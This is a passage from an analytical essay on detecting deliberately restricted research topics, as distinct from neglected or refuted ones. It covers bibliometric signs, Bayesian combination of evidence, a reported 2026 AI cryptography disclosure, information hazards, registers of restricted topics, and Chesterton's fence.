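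The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also saw the United States lag early and then recover, but they found only 42 stem cell papers in the five years after the first major study, too few to say much about those years. Furman and colleagues had more early data because they counted every paper that cited the core articles. The temporary dip seems real, but it doesn't show up in a share calculated over the whole decade.

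Stricter rules had a clearer effect on the publication record. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, where laws, policies or cultural norms constrained research on human embryonic stem cells. These countries contributed 11% of the papers on those cells, but 28% of other stem cell papers and 25% of papers on RNA interference. Their scientists clearly had the skills for closely related work, so a general lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the gap.

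A novelty check that pooled all countries would have correctly found no literature gap here, because other scientists were doing the work. Comparing countries is most useful when a restriction is local and a researcher wants to know why one place has published little. It cannot reveal a halt that scientists everywhere follow, as with mirror life.

### Too few papers for the size of the problem

Another approach is to predict how many papers a topic should have. In 1996, the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control", and later extended similar restrictions to other agencies. The law did not ban gun research, but Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues describe in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* how the law left officials and researchers unsure what they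 could study, and how funding fell.

*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (Stark and Shah, 2017) fitted a line relating death rate to number of publications for the 30 leading causes of death in the United States, with both on logarithmic scales. The line predicted 38,897 publications on gun violence between 2004 and 2015, but there were 1,738, or 4.5% of the prediction. Federal funding was $22 million, or 1.6% of the $1.4 billion predicted.

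Those shortfalls are large, but death counts are a crude guide to how much research to expect. The Trace (2017) reported that critics were angry about the study's comparison with sepsis, which killed about as many people and had roughly 25 times as many publications. Injury research in general gets little support. Falls were the only cause of death with less funding than gun violence relative to death rate, and Congress had not restricted research on falls. A program that used funding shortfalls to find restricted topics would therefore have wrongly ranked falls first.

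A comparison over time can rule out some of these objections, because the publication rate for a topic that was always understudied should not change when a rule takes effect. Stark and Shah report that Ladapo and colleagues found that gun-violence publications grew less than expected between 1991 and 2010. This is consistent with the 1996 law having an effect, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from lost funding and how much from researchers' caution.

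The 1,738 publications also show that a deliberate restriction can reduce research on a topic without ending it. An idea about gun violence would have many near neighbours in an embedding search and might get quite a low novelty score, even though specific studies, such as those that needed federal money, would be missing.

### A decline that began too early

A fall in the number of papers can be mistaken for the effect of a moratorium, as with research on H5N1 bird flu. *Bibliometric analysis of highly pathogenic avian influenza research globally* (2025) found 8,411 articles from 2003 to 2023. The annual number peaked in 2009 and 2010, then gradually declined. The decline began before the voluntary moratorium of 2012–2013, so a lower count in 2013 than in 2010 is not enough to conclude that the moratorium reduced research.

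The wider fall could have many causes. Interest in influenza may have peaked during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The count also covers far more than the halted experiments, including work on vaccines, outbreaks and infections in birds. It averages about 400 articles a year, so if the halt had prevented a hypothetical 20 papers a year, the total would have fallen by only 5%, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

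To detect such a halt, a program would need to count papers on the particular kind of experiment, month by month, and check that the change began at about the right time. But counts this narrow can fall to zero by chance. If a type of experiment normally produces two papers a year, about 14% of years would have none. A program that monitored 1,000 such topics would find about 135 with no papers in any given year, even if nobody had stopped on purpose.

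### Which signs are visible in time

Some of the signs in these cases could have warned a reader during the halt, while others became visible only when it ended.

| Sign | Case | When an outsider could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt stop in a busy field | American fission papers from mid-1940 | Within months |
| Authors or firms leaving a topic together | Patent owners with many secrecy orders | Within a few years, but the link to secrecy only afterwards |
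| Missing follow-up to cited work | Public patents that secret ones had cited | At the time for large groups, but the cause only afterwards |
| Differences between countries | Embryonic stem cell research | At the time, if researchers elsewhere continue |
| Too few papers for the topic's importance | Gun violence | At the time |
| Delayed vocabulary | New terms from secret wartime patents | Only afterwards |
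| Old submission dates | Plutonium papers printed in 1946 | Only afterwards |

The signs most specific to a deliberate stop appear only after it ends. A paper published five years after it was submitted, or a cluster of new terms that enters print all at once, is difficult to explain without secrecy. The earlier signs show fewer papers than expected, which can also happen when researchers neglect a topic or find it too difficult.

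Authors leaving a topic together may be the most promising early sign, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gross tracked patent owners rather than individual scientists, and none of the other studies followed researchers by name from one topic to another. A program could do this with ordinary publication data. If most of the leading authors on a question left it in the same year and kept publishing on related ones, a general loss of people or money would not explain the change well.

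All but one of the early signs depend on earlier publications or on researchers elsewhere who continue. The exception is a topic having fewer papers than its importance would suggest. When scientists stop before anyone has published, no series of papers breaks off and no group of authors visibly leaves the field. For mirror cells, a graph of published reports would show zero both before and after the 2024 warning.

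## Telling suppression from neglect and from difficulty

A shortage of papers is evidence of a deliberate gap only if neglect and difficulty would have left a different record. Fission and the wartime patents show what the record can look like when people stop or withhold work on purpose. Well-documented cases of neglected and failed topics left some similar traces.

### Neglect: papers that waited decades

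People who study citations call a paper a sleeping beauty if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it heavily. Anyone could have read the paper during those years, but scientists didn't follow it up, usually because they hadn't yet seen a use for it.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for this pattern in 22 million papers published over more than a century. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line on the way:

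beauty coefficient = sum over the years up to the peak of (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

Suppose a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20. The line rises by 2 a year, so the shortfalls are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18, which add up to a coefficient of 90. A paper whose citations climbed steadily to the same peak would score 0.

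The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions, whose citations took off in 2002. A 1958 paper on making graphitic oxide came second, and its citations took off in 2007, soon after physicists isolated graphene. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Neglect therefore often seems to end when researchers in a different field find a use for old work.

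Long-neglected papers on the same topic can start attracting citations at about the same time. Two of the top 15 papers, from 1936 and 1944, concern how liquids wet rough or porous surfaces, and their citations took off in 2003 and 2002, respectively. The vocabulary of secret wartime patents also spread suddenly after 1945, so a burst of interest doesn't prove that a restriction has ended. Publication dates distinguish the two cases, because the wetting papers had been in libraries for about sixty years before interest rose, while the patents had been unavailable.

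A scientist's fame is a poor guide to whether an idea that nobody followed up was suppressed. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics is among the top 15 papers for delayed recognition, with an awakening in 1994. Eugene Garfield, a founder of citation analysis, wrote a paper about delayed recognition in 1980. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that Garfield's paper had only 10 citations by 2004 and a weak awakening in 2007.

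All of these papers were eventually noticed, which is unusual. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 papers with few or no citations in their first five years become sleeping beauties. The figure depends on the definition, since Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. But most ignored papers evidently stay ignored, and a neglected idea is hard to tell from a worthless one until somebody finds a use for it.

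### Difficulty: cold fusion and polywater

In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion near room temperature, known as cold fusion. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 246 publications on cold fusion in 1989 and 320 in 1990. The number fell to 177 in 1991 and 96 in 1992, then declined gradually to 20 by 2001.

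The reasons for the fall were public. Other laboratories reported that they had tried and failed to reproduce the effect. A 25-person panel advising the US Department of Energy visited six laboratories, studied at least 114 papers and other communications, and held five public meetings, according to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). The panel reported in November 1989, eight months after the announcement, that the evidence did not support the claim.

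Polywater disappeared more completely. Soviet scientists had described it in 1962 as a new form of water, but its odd properties came from impurities. Ackermann counted 129 publications in 1971, 56 in 1972, 13 in 1973 and 5 in 1974, and found none after that. A refuted topic can therefore end almost as sharply as a suppressed one, especially in a program's yearly paper counts.

The number of authors in both fields rose and fell with the number of papers. A refutation can also make authors leave together, which had looked like the most promising early sign of a deliberate stop. A program would therefore need to check whether anyone published a failure before the authors left.

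Collaboration may provide another clue. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, describe how the number of co-authorship links in a field grows with its number of authors:

links = constant × authors^α

If α is 1.2, a field that grows to ten times as many authors has about 16 times as many links, so each author has more collaborators on average. In an earlier study, Bettencourt and Kaiser found α above 1 in almost every field, mostly between 1.05 and 1.38. Only cold fusion had a value consistent with 1, so its network grew without becoming denser. They associate density with shared questions and methods, which a field built on an unrepeatable result may never develop. But cold fusion is only one failed field, and a secret field could look equally sparse to outsiders because its joint papers are missing.

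### Comparing the traces

The table compares the typical traces of suppression, neglect and difficulty. The entries on whether later papers name the question are partly inferred, because none of these studies measured it.

| Trace | Suppression | Neglect | Difficulty or refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the decline | Sudden if a halt is well enforced; partial if only funding stops | None, because output was always low | A burst, then a fall over a few years, sometimes with a long tail |
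| Negative results | Few or none | Few or none | Usually several, before or during the fall |
| What the authors did next | Moved to related topics, or continued in secret | Worked on other things, with no shared departure | Most left; a few may have carried on |
| Whether later papers name the question as open | Rarely if the restriction is quiet; often, with the reason, if it is public | Rarely | Often if it is hard; if refuted, they call it closed |
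| What happened when the gap closed | Withheld work appeared with old dates, or halted work resumed | Another field took up old public work | New methods or money produced new results, or the gap never closed |

Negative results are the best way to distinguish difficulty from suppression and neglect, but they don't help tell the other two apart. If researchers once worked on the topic, the pattern of decline in their work over time helps distinguish suppression from neglect.

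When the dates of a suspected restriction are known, timing can add considerable evidence of suppression. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* plots the frequency of religious terms in Russian books. It dropped around the 1920s, stayed fairly flat, and began to rise in the 1990s, which fits the start and end of Soviet restrictions on religion. A drop followed by a rise when the restriction ends is more convincing than a drop alone, but the rise can't be observed until then.

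A topic may also appear less often because the collection of texts has changed. In Google's English books, "Figure" with a capital letter overtook "figure" during the 1960s. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* gives this as an example of how the collection samples books inconsistently over time. A program should therefore compare a topic with related topics in the same collection before attributing a fall to suppression.

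### Combining two signs

No single sign is enough to tell whether a topic is unexplored because of suppression, neglect or difficulty, but Bayes' rule can combine several. It starts with how common each explanation is, then adjusts for how likely each is to produce the observed signs.

In the earlier worked example, about 3,720 ideas passed a pipeline's scoring, and 20 of them, or 0.54%, were deliberate gaps. Suppose an auditor finds that papers on one idea stopped abruptly and that nobody published a negative result. The number of ideas of each kind that should show both signs is

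ideas with both signs = ideas that passed × probability of an abrupt stop × probability of no negative results

All of the inputs below are invented. The probabilities roughly follow the historical cases, but nobody has measured them.

| Kind of gap | Ideas that passed | Abrupt stop | No negative results | Expected with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Neglected | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 36 |
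| Intractable | 1,200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Low value | about 500 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 9 |
| All | about 3,720 | | | 79.8 |

The chance that the idea is a deliberate gap is 10.8 ÷ 79.8, or about 13.5%. The abrupt stop alone raises it from 0.54% to 6.6%, and the lack of negative results then roughly doubles it by ruling out most of the intractable gaps.

An idea with both signs is still much more likely to have been neglected than avoided on purpose, so blocking it automatically would usually be a mistake. But the signs are useful for deciding where to look. Someone who investigated only these 80 ideas, instead of all 3,720, would find about 11 of the 20 deliberate gaps.

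### Signs that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within each kind of gap, one sign doesn't affect the chance of the other. That is doubtful for intractable gaps. If researchers left because of published failures, then intractable topics that stopped abruptly should nearly always have published negative results. Lowering their chance of having none from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the final answer from 13.5% to 17.5%. But if abrupt stops mostly happen in tiny fields, where a few people fail and never write it up, the chance of having none might be 0.6, which would lower the final answer to 8.5%.

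Counting the same evidence twice causes a larger error. Suppose the auditor adds a third sign, that the authors all left at once, and gives it the same probabilities as the abrupt stop. If the auditor treats the signs as independent, the estimated chance of a deliberate gap rises from 13.5% to 66%. But papers usually stop because authors leave, so the third sign may add almost no information, and the correct estimate could still be close to 13.5%.

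A cautious approach is to count closely related signs as one. With enough past cases, a program could instead measure how often each combination of signs occurs under each cause, without assuming that the signs are independent.

### Cases the signs handle badly

Topics that nobody ever began, such as mirror cells, show no decline in research. In the example, an idea with neither an abrupt stop nor any negative results still has a 0.3% chance of having been avoided deliberately, compared with 0.54% before the auditor checked for those signs. The absence of a decline is therefore weak evidence that a topic is unrestricted.

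Unpublished failures make a difficult topic look suppressed. Suppose five laboratories try an experiment, all fail, and each has a 30% chance of publishing. The chance that none publishes is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If only two laboratories try, it is 49%. A lack of published failures is therefore stronger evidence against difficulty in a large field than in a small one. The probability of finding no published failures on a difficult topic should not be a single value, such as 0.2, for both.

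The reason a topic is unexplored can also change over time. The Soviet papers on polywater got little attention until an American group reported confirming the discovery in 1969. Ackermann attributes the delay to their publication in Russian-language journals during the Cold War. An automated check should therefore have flagged possible neglect in 1966 and possible refutation in 1974.

The gap in cold fusion research has had more than one cause at once. The US Department of Energy's 1989 and 2004 reviews rejected the evidence for fusion but advised that further proposals on related materials go through ordinary peer review. *Announcement of Teaming Partner List for an upcoming Exploratory Topic* (2022), from ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk research, acknowledged that this had not happened. It described a stalemate in which researchers lacked the funding to produce the rigorous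 results that might have attracted funding.

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Price (2022) calls cold fusion a "reputation trap", meaning that scientists avoid the subject because anyone who takes it seriously risks being dismissed along with it. Price argues that failed replications justify only a provisional rejection, so they can't explain why scientists ignored later reports of success. Scientists also had ordinary reasons to avoid the subject. ARPA-E notes that nobody could reliably repeat the key results and that the reports typically fell short of what leading journals require.

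Later work supports both explanations, but for different questions. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) describes how a group of laboratories re-examined the original claim because they thought scientists might have abandoned it too soon. They found no evidence of the effect, so failed experiments would probably have been enough to explain the gap in research on that claim.

Researchers were able to answer a related question. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported that ARPA-E had announced $10 million that year for eight projects to settle whether low-energy nuclear reactions deserve more research. In July 2026, researchers reported firing deuterium ions at metal foils loaded with deuterium. At energies below 2.5 kiloelectronvolts, some foils had fusion rates about a quintillion (10¹⁸) times higher than theory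 predicts for nuclei outside a material, according to AZoM's *Materials-Driven Fusion Approach Opens New Era for Nuclear Science*. ARPA-E funded the experiment, according to Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter*.

This does not support the 1989 claim. An ion at 2.5 kiloelectronvolts has about 100,000 times the typical thermal energy of a particle at room temperature, and fusion is already extremely rare at such energies. But the stigma of the failed claim may have kept people away from a reasonable question about how metals affect fusion. An auditor who labelled the whole area "refuted" would have missed that question, so it's better to explain each question separately.

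Reviewers can also present a deliberate restriction as a quality problem. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* describes an experiment in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave plausible reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. Nobody could have detected this inconsistency from a single rejection. Conversely, authors may believe they were censored when their work was simply weak.

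### Testing the method on lifted restrictions

Researchers could replace the invented probabilities with measured ones. They would collect past restrictions whose start and end are documented, such as the withholding of fission papers and of classes of wartime patents, and the 2014 pause on funding pathogen research, then check whether a program could have recognised each one while it was still in force.

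The researchers should give the program only what a reader could have seen at the time. For a test set in mid-1941, they would remove all later papers and citations, along with any terms that became known only through later releases. They would have to sort papers by publication date, because sorting by submission date would place the plutonium papers printed in 1946 back in 1941 and reveal the answer. Repeating the test six months, one year and three years into each restriction would show how soon the signs appear.

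The method is harder to test with a language model, because a model trained on accounts of the Manhattan Project could take the reason fission papers disappeared from its training data. A correct answer would then not show that the method works. The researchers could give the model only counts and anonymous labels ("topic 14, 96 papers, then none"), use a model trained on older text, or use a statistical program with no outside information.

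Researchers should compare each restricted topic with topics of similar size and growth from the same period. Some of these should be neglected topics that later revived, and others refuted topics such as polywater. Researchers should fix the scoring rule before they run the test, and keep all the papers from some restrictions out of the data used to tune it. If papers from the same restriction were used for both tuning and testing, the program could learn to recognise that restriction.

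The mix of cases also matters. With 100 gaps of each kind and the invented probabilities above, about 60 would show both signs, and 54 of those would be deliberate. The method would appear to be right 91% of the time, although in the example pipeline it is right only 13.5% of the time. The test should therefore measure how often the signs occur under each cause and apply those rates to a realistic mix.

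Neglected topics need the largest sample because they are so numerous in practice. If 2 of 100 neglected topics stopped abruptly, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 7%. That uncertainty alone would turn the 13.5% into a range of roughly 6% to 22%.

Some of the comparison topics may also be restricted without anybody knowing. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for training a program when only some positive cases are known, notes that an unlabelled case may be a true negative or a positive that nobody identified. A topic with no known restriction is likewise unlabelled. If the program flags it, the researchers might count a correct answer as a false alarm, so they should investigate flagged topics before scoring them.

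The known restrictions may also be unrepresentative of all restrictions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that people often choose known cases because these are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. This conflicts with the common assumption, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls "selected completely at random", that the known positives are a random sample of all positives.

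Both reasons apply to lifted restrictions. Governments release secrets once they consider them harmless, so the most sensitive ones may never enter the sample. Official halts are also easier to find than ideas a scientist quietly dropped, because they leave documents. Historians tend to write about large, abrupt stops in busy fields, which are the easiest to detect. If research stopped abruptly under 60% of the lifted restrictions but in only 20% of the deliberate gaps a pipeline encounters, the chance that the gap in the example was deliberate would be 5% instead of 13.5%.

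Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for selection bias improved their programs even when they did not know how the known cases had been selected. But no correction can reliably make up for a kind of restriction that is missing from the sample. Researchers should therefore report results separately for classified work, moratoria and self-censorship, and they would probably have to build the self-censorship sample from interviews with scientists.

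## Checking sources outside the research literature

The publication record can suggest that a gap is deliberate, but it rarely includes the reason. In the earlier example, only about 11 of the 80 ideas with both an abrupt stop and no negative results were deliberate gaps. To identify them, an auditor needs to find a document that records why the work stopped, or ask someone who knows.

### Where to look, and in what order

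It makes sense to start with documents, which an auditor can download without telling anyone about the idea. Specialists come last because asking them usually means describing the idea.

| Source, in order | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium statements | Halts that scientists announced, usually with reasons | Private agreements, and signatories who later change their minds |
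| Funder rules | Work that a government or charity won't pay for | Work paid for with other money |
| Dual-use oversight policies | Research that needs review because someone could misuse it, mostly in the life sciences | Most other fields, and the results of individual reviews |
| Journal policies | Grounds on which editors may refuse or shorten a paper | The papers they refused, and work nobody submitted |
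| Export-control lists | Goods, software and technical information that need a licence to leave the country | Most basic research, and anything too new to be listed |
| Specialists in the field | Unwritten norms, failed attempts and quiet decisions | Whatever they don't know or may not discuss |

Mirror life is close to the best case because the 2024 statement in *Science* gives the scope of the halt and the reasons for it. The American funding policy of July 2026 is harder to use because it covers mirror organisms in a footnote, which a program that searched only titles and summaries would miss.

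Journal policies are usually much vaguer. In 2003, a group of editors that included those of *Science* and *Nature* said they might occasionally reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefits, but they did not list any topics. An auditor can learn from such a policy that editors may have rejected papers, but not whether they rejected one on the question at hand.

### Why a matching category seldom settles the question

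Most of these documents describe categories much broader than the single study a pipeline proposes. The US export-control list, for example, covers encryption partly by key length, and practically every modern cipher exceeds its 56-bit threshold. But the export rules largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish. A proposal to study a modern cipher would therefore match the list even though nobody had restricted the study.

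The July policy has a similar problem, because two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a study has a "substantial risk" of making a biological agent more harmful or only a "potential" to do so.

Suppose 500 of a pipeline's ideas fall within such a category, and reviewers would stop 10 of them. A matching idea then has a 2% chance of being restricted. Blocking every match would lose 490 acceptable ideas to stop 10, so it is better to treat a match as a reason to ask someone.

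Sometimes the criteria are secret too. Under US law, the patent office must keep an invention secret if the head of an interested agency believes publishing it would be "detrimental to national security". USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) repeats this test without giving technical criteria. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2018 that the government had not released the criteria it was using, so the public could not know the real scope of invention secrecy.

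An outsider cannot apply a test that depends on an official's opinion and unpublished criteria. Challenges to secrecy orders reveal little about the criteria either, because they are rare and the defence agencies decide them. The patent office expects about 5 petitions a year to cancel an order and 20 to change one or permit disclosure, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. An auditor's failure to find a public rule against an idea is therefore only weak evidence that the idea is unrestricted.

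### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

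The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, and urged everyone to adopt those standards sooner.

Official warnings had begun three days earlier. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement with two other government offices, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use on 3 December, but that its technology chief gave no specifics.

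There is less evidence that the government asked for a halt. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

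The joint statement doesn't mention a request. It argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests the companies are continuing at least some of the work. An auditor could therefore record the withheld results as confirmed by the people who hold them, and the moratorium as reported but unconfirmed.

Someone who read only published research would have a very different picture. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

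On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The main result was an attack that beats known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Independent researchers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Still, Anthropic acknowledged that the results lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics, according to Anews (*Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026).

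| | Published research up to 30 November | Statements and news up to 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected | Post-quantum schemes and a weakened cipher | Some unnamed algorithms in current use |
| Post-quantum standards | Slightly less trustworthy in the long term | Unaffected by the withheld findings, and worth adopting sooner |
| Practical risk | None at present | Not immediate, but serious enough to speed up the switch |
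| Unpublished results | No sign of any | Two companies have them |

Someone who read only the papers might reasonably have become more wary of the new standards and stayed with the old algorithms, the opposite of the official advice. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, but the same reader might have assumed it was about the lattice papers.

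A pipeline would probably have made a similar mistake. A proposal to look for weaknesses in a widely used algorithm would match no published result, so a strict novelty check would classify it as new. The published successes would also make the proposal look feasible.

Timing limits what outside sources can add. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer and had kept the secret for months. In October, an auditor who consulted every source in the first table would probably have found nothing about these discoveries.

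Specialists were suspicious slightly before the official warnings. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that the companies were almost certainly holding major cryptographic discoveries. But false rumours also spread, and an OpenAI executive had to deny one about a supposed proof. An auditor who asks specialists should find out whether they have direct knowledge or are repeating what they heard.

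The disclosure confirms that a deliberate gap exists somewhere in the cryptography in current use, but it still does not show whether a particular proposal is restricted. A researcher who wants to test one algorithm cannot tell whether the companies have already broken it, and no public rule forbids the test.

### How checking can create a hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom calls the risk from information such as detailed instructions a data hazard. A general idea can also be hazardous without the details. An attention hazard arises when pointing to information, which may already be known, helps people see which of many possibilities is worth pursuing.

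A list of deliberate gaps would create an attention hazard even if it contained only topic names. People with harmful aims have far more possibilities than they can investigate, and the list would show them which ones informed people considered powerful or dangerous. In the earlier example, someone who picked accepted ideas at random would examine an average of 186 for each deliberate gap they found, but only about 7 if they picked from the 80 ideas with both signs. An auditor's list of suspicious ideas would spare them much of this searching, so it needs protection even though most of its entries are harmless.

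A list of exceptions can be informative too. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) looked at which older algorithms the NSA still accepts as a temporary measure and used them to guess which family the discovery affects. The guess may be wrong, and outsiders cannot check Wang's suspicion that the agency had also known of the weakness for years. But every reassurance rules out some possibilities. If 16 families of algorithms had seemed equally likely and public statements ruled out 14, an attacker would have only two left to examine.

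Complete silence would not have removed the hazard, since Flerov inferred a secret project from missing papers. It would also have given users of the affected algorithms no reason to replace them quickly. Publishing a warning without the method gives defenders some of the benefit of disclosure, but it also tells attackers that there is something to find.

Checking can also reveal information. Whoever runs a search service or a language model can usually see what people ask, so a precise query shows them that someone is considering the idea. Thousands of queries from one pipeline could reveal a company's research plans. Some operators may act on what they see. *Global Times*' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* reports complaints from Chinese researchers that asking foreign models security questions can lead to identity checks or suspended accounts. *Global Times*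 is a state newspaper arguing for Chinese models, so its report is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Public registers, private registers and human reviewers

A public register would list research restrictions that had already been announced, with the date, the scope and a link to the original statement. Pipeline operators could download the whole list and search it locally, so nobody else would see their queries. The register would still draw some attention to its entries, but it could limit this by giving no more detail than the original statements. It would miss topics restricted by classification or self-censorship, which are the ones most likely to get high novelty scores.

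A private register could include some of those quieter restrictions, but its operator would have to keep the entries secret while letting people check ideas against them. Publishing each entry as a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the text, would not reliably keep them secret. A program cannot directly turn a hash back into the text, but anyone can hash guesses until one matches.

On 29 November, just before Anthropic released its lattice papers, the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of one paper's title without adding random text to make it harder to guess. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's timeline. Research topics may be even easier to guess. An ordinary laptop would need about a second to hash all 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 concepts.

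SecureDNA, a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, uses a cryptographic protocol to compare each order with a list of hazards without revealing either to the other side. A register of deliberately avoided research topics would be harder to check this way because people can describe the same idea in many different words. Even with perfect matching, a user with unlimited queries could submit every plausible topic and learn which ones were on the register. The operator would have to limit queries and verify users' identities, and a single theft could still expose the whole register.

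Sending ideas to a human reviewer avoids the need for a list. The reviewer can ask what the researchers intend to do, recognise the same idea in different words, and consult someone else if necessary. But at an hour per idea, reviewing all 3,720 accepted ideas would take about two working years, while reviewing only the 80 with both signs would take two weeks. The reviewer also learns the idea, so the pipeline's owner needs someone who will keep it confidential.

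A reviewer who knows about secret work may reveal it just by rejecting an idea. The reviewer can reduce this risk by giving the same reply, such as "do not pursue", to ideas that are dangerous, pointless or already done. If only 2 of 10 rejections concern secret work, someone who sees only the rejection can infer a 20% chance that the idea does. The drawback is that the auditor doesn't learn why the gap exists.

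For most pipelines, the best arrangement is probably to download a public register and have a person review any idea that matches an entry or has a suspicious publication record. A private register is easier to justify for an organisation that already holds the sensitive information, such as a government department, because compiling it would expose fewer new secrets. Any of these arrangements will leave some ideas unexplained, so the pipeline will need a default for them.

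## Choosing a default when a gap has no known explanation

When a gap has no known explanation, a pipeline could proceed with any idea that passes scoring, look for an explanation first and proceed if none turns up, or stop until somebody finds one. The best-known argument against simply proceeding is Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why it was put up.

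### Chesterton's fence

In "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in the 1929 collection *The Thing*, G. K. Chesterton imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy it once he has found out what it was for.

The argument depends on people building fences deliberately, so somebody must have had a reason for putting this one up. The reason may have been bad, or may no longer apply, but nobody can judge that without knowing what it was.

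A gap in the literature doesn't show that anyone chose to leave it. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 3,720 accepted ideas fell in deliberate gaps, so an auditor who applied Chesterton's rule to all 3,720 would mostly be looking for decisions that nobody had made. The auditor also wouldn't know when to stop looking, because failing to find a reason doesn't distinguish a well-hidden one from one that never existed.

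The principle therefore needs some evidence of intent before it applies. A published moratorium is a fence in Chesterton's sense. An abrupt stop with no published failures is weaker evidence, since it gave only a 13.5% chance of a deliberate gap in the example.

*Chesterton's Missing Fence* (jasoncrawford, 2025) reverses the principle. Before restoring a fence that people tore down, a reformer should learn what problems it caused. This is good advice for someone who wants to revive an expired moratorium. It doesn't help much with gaps, because tearing down a fence, like building one, is something people did, while a gap may exist without anyone having done anything.

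One reader had expected the title to introduce a different argument, closer to the problem here, that a path may have no fence because someone considered building one and decided against it. Programmers run into this when a colleague rejects several designs for good reasons but documents only the one they chose. The next programmer mistakes a missing feature for an oversight, adds it, and causes the trouble their colleague foresaw. Self-censorship leaves gaps of this kind.

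Another reader objected that the earlier programmer often hadn't considered the feature, and that the next programmer can't tell whether it was considered or not. At this reader's last job, the usual explanation was that nobody had thought of it or that the code was old. The reader added that programmers can easily try a change and undo it. Many experiments can't be tried and undone so easily.

### The unilateralist's curse

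A team that finds no reason to hold back may have misjudged the risk, and the more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can start something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would do good. The person with the most optimistic estimate then determines the outcome, even if everybody means well and nobody is biased.

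If an action would be harmful, and each of N teams has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, then

chance that at least one team goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 20 teams and a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one team adopts a strict rule and the other 19 don't, it falls only to 62%.

Some of the damage can be permanent. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

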